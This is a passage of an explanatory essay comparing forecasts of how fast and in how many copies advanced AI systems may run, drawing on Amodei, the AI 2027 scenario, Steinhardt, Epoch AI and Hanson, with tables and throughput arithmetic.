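Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much wider range in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described "powerful AI" that would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This measure is broader than tokens per second because it covers reading and acting as well as writing. Based on the cluster sizes expected by about 2027, he wrote that the developer could run millions of copies on the hardware used for training. He warned that the physical world or other software might slow the AI down.

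Amodei repeated both figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The essay also compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. The 50 million is an illustration rather than a calculated number of copies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two.

Speed is part of Anthropic's description, so an equally able but slow system would not fully match it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* also interprets Anthropic's forecast as predicting many copies running at fairly high speeds.

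### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives the most detailed figures. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research. The December figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

| Date | System | Copies | Speed multiple | Pace of algorithmic progress |
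|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 200,000 | 30 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 | – | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman researcher | 300,000 | 50 | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 1 million | 50 | 2,000 times |

The last column shows how many times faster AI methods improve than they would if people worked without AI. In March, 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed make this progress only four times as fast, because coding is one part of research and OpenBrain has limited computing power for experiments.

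AI 2027 uses the number 30 in two ways. In the scenario's chart of copies and speeds, it refers to thinking speed, where a person thinks at 10 words a second. The project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as one that finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time, whether or not it writes 30 times as fast. A system that coded as well as the best engineer but at the same speed wouldn't qualify. The forecast date for the first superhuman coder therefore doesn't apply to the first human-level one, which could arrive earlier and be slower.

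Dean calculates token speeds from memory bandwidth. In early 2027, OpenBrain has 4,000 specialised chips that can each read 720 terabytes a second. Its model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes, and each copy has about 0.025 terabytes of stored results to reread. Dean's assumptions imply this formula:

tokens per second = total bandwidth ÷ (sets of weights × 5 + copies × 0.025)

With 1,000 sets of weights, each spread over four chips, and 300,000 copies, the result is 230 tokens a second, which matches Dean's average for the first quarter of 2027.

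The formula leaves out the time chips need to exchange results, which Dean thought was unlikely to make much difference. But Dean's model has 250 layers, so it would need 750 exchanges per token if each layer needed three, as Nvidia's researchers assumed for Llama 3 70B. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, the speed would fall from 230 to about 84 tokens a second. At 1.5 microseconds, it would fall to about 183.

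Dean also shows how much total output can fall when each copy runs faster. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but produces 93% less text in total.

### One baseline for all the forecasts

Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, gives a common baseline for the forecasts that specify a rate of thinking in words.

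| Forecast | Published multiple | Human words a minute | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, standard | 5 | 380 | 42 | 13 |
| Steinhardt, reduced throughput | 125 | 380 | about 1,050 | 317 |
| AI 2027, March 2027 | 30 | 600 | 400 | 120 |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 50 | 600 | 667 | 200 |

AI 2027 uses a human baseline of 600 words a minute, two and a half times the average speed of silent reading, so its multiples are conservative compared with most others. Its multiple of 30 would be 47 on Steinhardt's baseline.

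### Changing the inputs by a factor of three

Steinhardt's forecast can be reproduced from three inputs. The model writes 2,500 tokens a minute, a person thinks at 500, and the hardware produces 750 million in total. Dividing the model's rate by the person's gives the speed multiple of 5. Dividing the hardware's total by the person's rate gives the work of 1.5 million people, assuming that the AI needs as many tokens for a task as a person does.

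| Assumption | Text multiple | Task multiple | Equivalent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| People think at 127 words a minute | 15 | 15 | 4.5 million |
| People think at 1,140 words a minute | 1.7 | 1.7 | 500,000 |
| AI needs three times as many tokens | 5 | 1.7 | 500,000 |
| AI needs a third as many tokens | 5 | 15 | 4.5 million |
| 1,140 words a minute and three times the tokens | 1.7 | 0.6 | 167,000 |
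| 127 words a minute and a third of the tokens | 15 | 45 | 13.5 million |

In every row, the hardware runs 300,000 copies, and each copy writes at the same speed. But the task multiple ranges from 0.6 to 45, so the same machine could be slower than a person or far faster. The number of equivalent people changes by the same factor, so when a forecast has both a high speed and a large workforce, both may come from one assumption about people.

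Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) faced the same problem with real data in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. They estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that equals the output of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so by that measure the same tokens equal the output of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they give a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

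At 103 tokens a second, GPT-5 would write the lower of those token counts, 100,000, in 16 minutes and the higher, a million, in 2.7 hours. It would be 3.7 times as fast as a person at the lower count and take 2.7 times as long at the higher. METR's finding that agents are usually several times faster than people suggests that the lower count is more typical, or that GPT-5 read many of these tokens instead of writing them.

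### The forecasts in late 2026

Steinhardt's speed forecast has held up well. According to a reader's comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like*, later versions of GPT-4 ran at 1,200 to 3,000 tokens a minute, or 2.4 to 6 times the human baseline. The strongest models of November 2026 run at roughly 4 to 15 times that baseline at standard speed, within the range Steinhardt expected for 2030. Some abilities arrived sooner than expected. Steinhardt cited a median forecast of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

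Amodei's range also fits the current models, which write 11 to 37 times as fast as people talk. In 2025, agents did office tasks about 8.5 times as fast as people, slightly below the range. Millions of copies were also plausible by then. If OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day came from copies writing at GPT-5's speed, about 2 million were running at any moment. Whether Amodei's forecast comes true now depends much more on what the AI can do than on how fast it runs.

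AI 2027's hardware spending looks realistic so far. The scenario has OpenBrain spending $40 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Its total for 2026 should be lower, because this spending has been growing fourfold a year.

The scenario's speeds are higher than those of ordinary services today, but not higher than that of the fastest one. Dean's average of 230 tokens a second for early 2027 is about two to seven times the standard speed of today's strongest models. OpenAI's Ultrafast service can already run GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second, which is faster than Agent-4. But Ultrafast has limited capacity, and its speed doesn't show that a developer could run 200,000 copies of a much larger model that fast.

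Research may be speeding up about as early as AI 2027 predicted, but without such fast copies. The scenario has AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. It assumes better algorithms normally account for half of all progress, so the overall pace would double. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was also about double, but it is uncertain, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase AI caused.

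The project's recent revisions concern dates more than speeds. In 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. This definition sets no fixed speed, so a slower system could meet it. The group has also published a newer scenario, AI 2040, according to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027.

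Nobody has emulated a human brain, so Hanson's forecast remains untested. He expects an emulated brain, or em, that thought twice as fast to cost twice as much per hour, so each thought would cost the same. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, charge twice as much per token for up to 2.5 times the speed. Their customers can therefore save money by running models more slowly, a reason most ems would not have.

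### Total computation against serial speed

Some researchers think the total amount of AI work matters much more than the speed of each copy. If a shortage of labour limits economic growth, a million copies at human speed should relieve the shortage about as much as 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. Denain and colleagues use this reasoning to count digital workers, and they acknowledge that they ignore how fast the models run.

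Hanson similarly argues that the speed of ems shouldn't much increase growth, even though he expects most of them to be very fast. In his account, the em economy grows quickly mainly because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce other equipment.

AI 2027 adds another reason for doubt. In its scenario, the company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 15 million researchers thinking at human speed in September 2027, but a shortage of computing power for experiments slows their work. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the company will use 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 6% for running AI researchers. Making the researchers think faster would help little if they were already waiting for experiments.

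But two groups that do the same amount of thinking in a year can take very different times to finish one project. The table shows how long Steinhardt's hardware would take to solve a problem that needs a year of human thought in which each step depends on the last.

| Speed multiple | Copies | Total work in a year | Time for the one-year problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million years | 1 year |
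| 5 | 300,000 | 1.5 million years | 73 days |
| 125 | 2,400 | 300,000 years | 3 days |

A company that had to repair a dangerous flaw within a week would need the fastest arrangement, even though it does only a fifth as much total work. Either of the slower arrangements would be better for a million unrelated repairs with no deadline.

Hanson gives several reasons to pay for speed in the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*. Fast ems would be useful when projects are racing each other, or when a project would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time. A fast mind could also outthink a slower one in a negotiation. Some work is hard to divide because its parts have to fit together, so one very fast em might write an entire software system or fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation.

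Extra copies may also duplicate each other's work, which the exponent λ in the economists' formula accounts for. Dean expects developers to shift somewhat towards faster copies in 2028, because adding more copies brings smaller returns.
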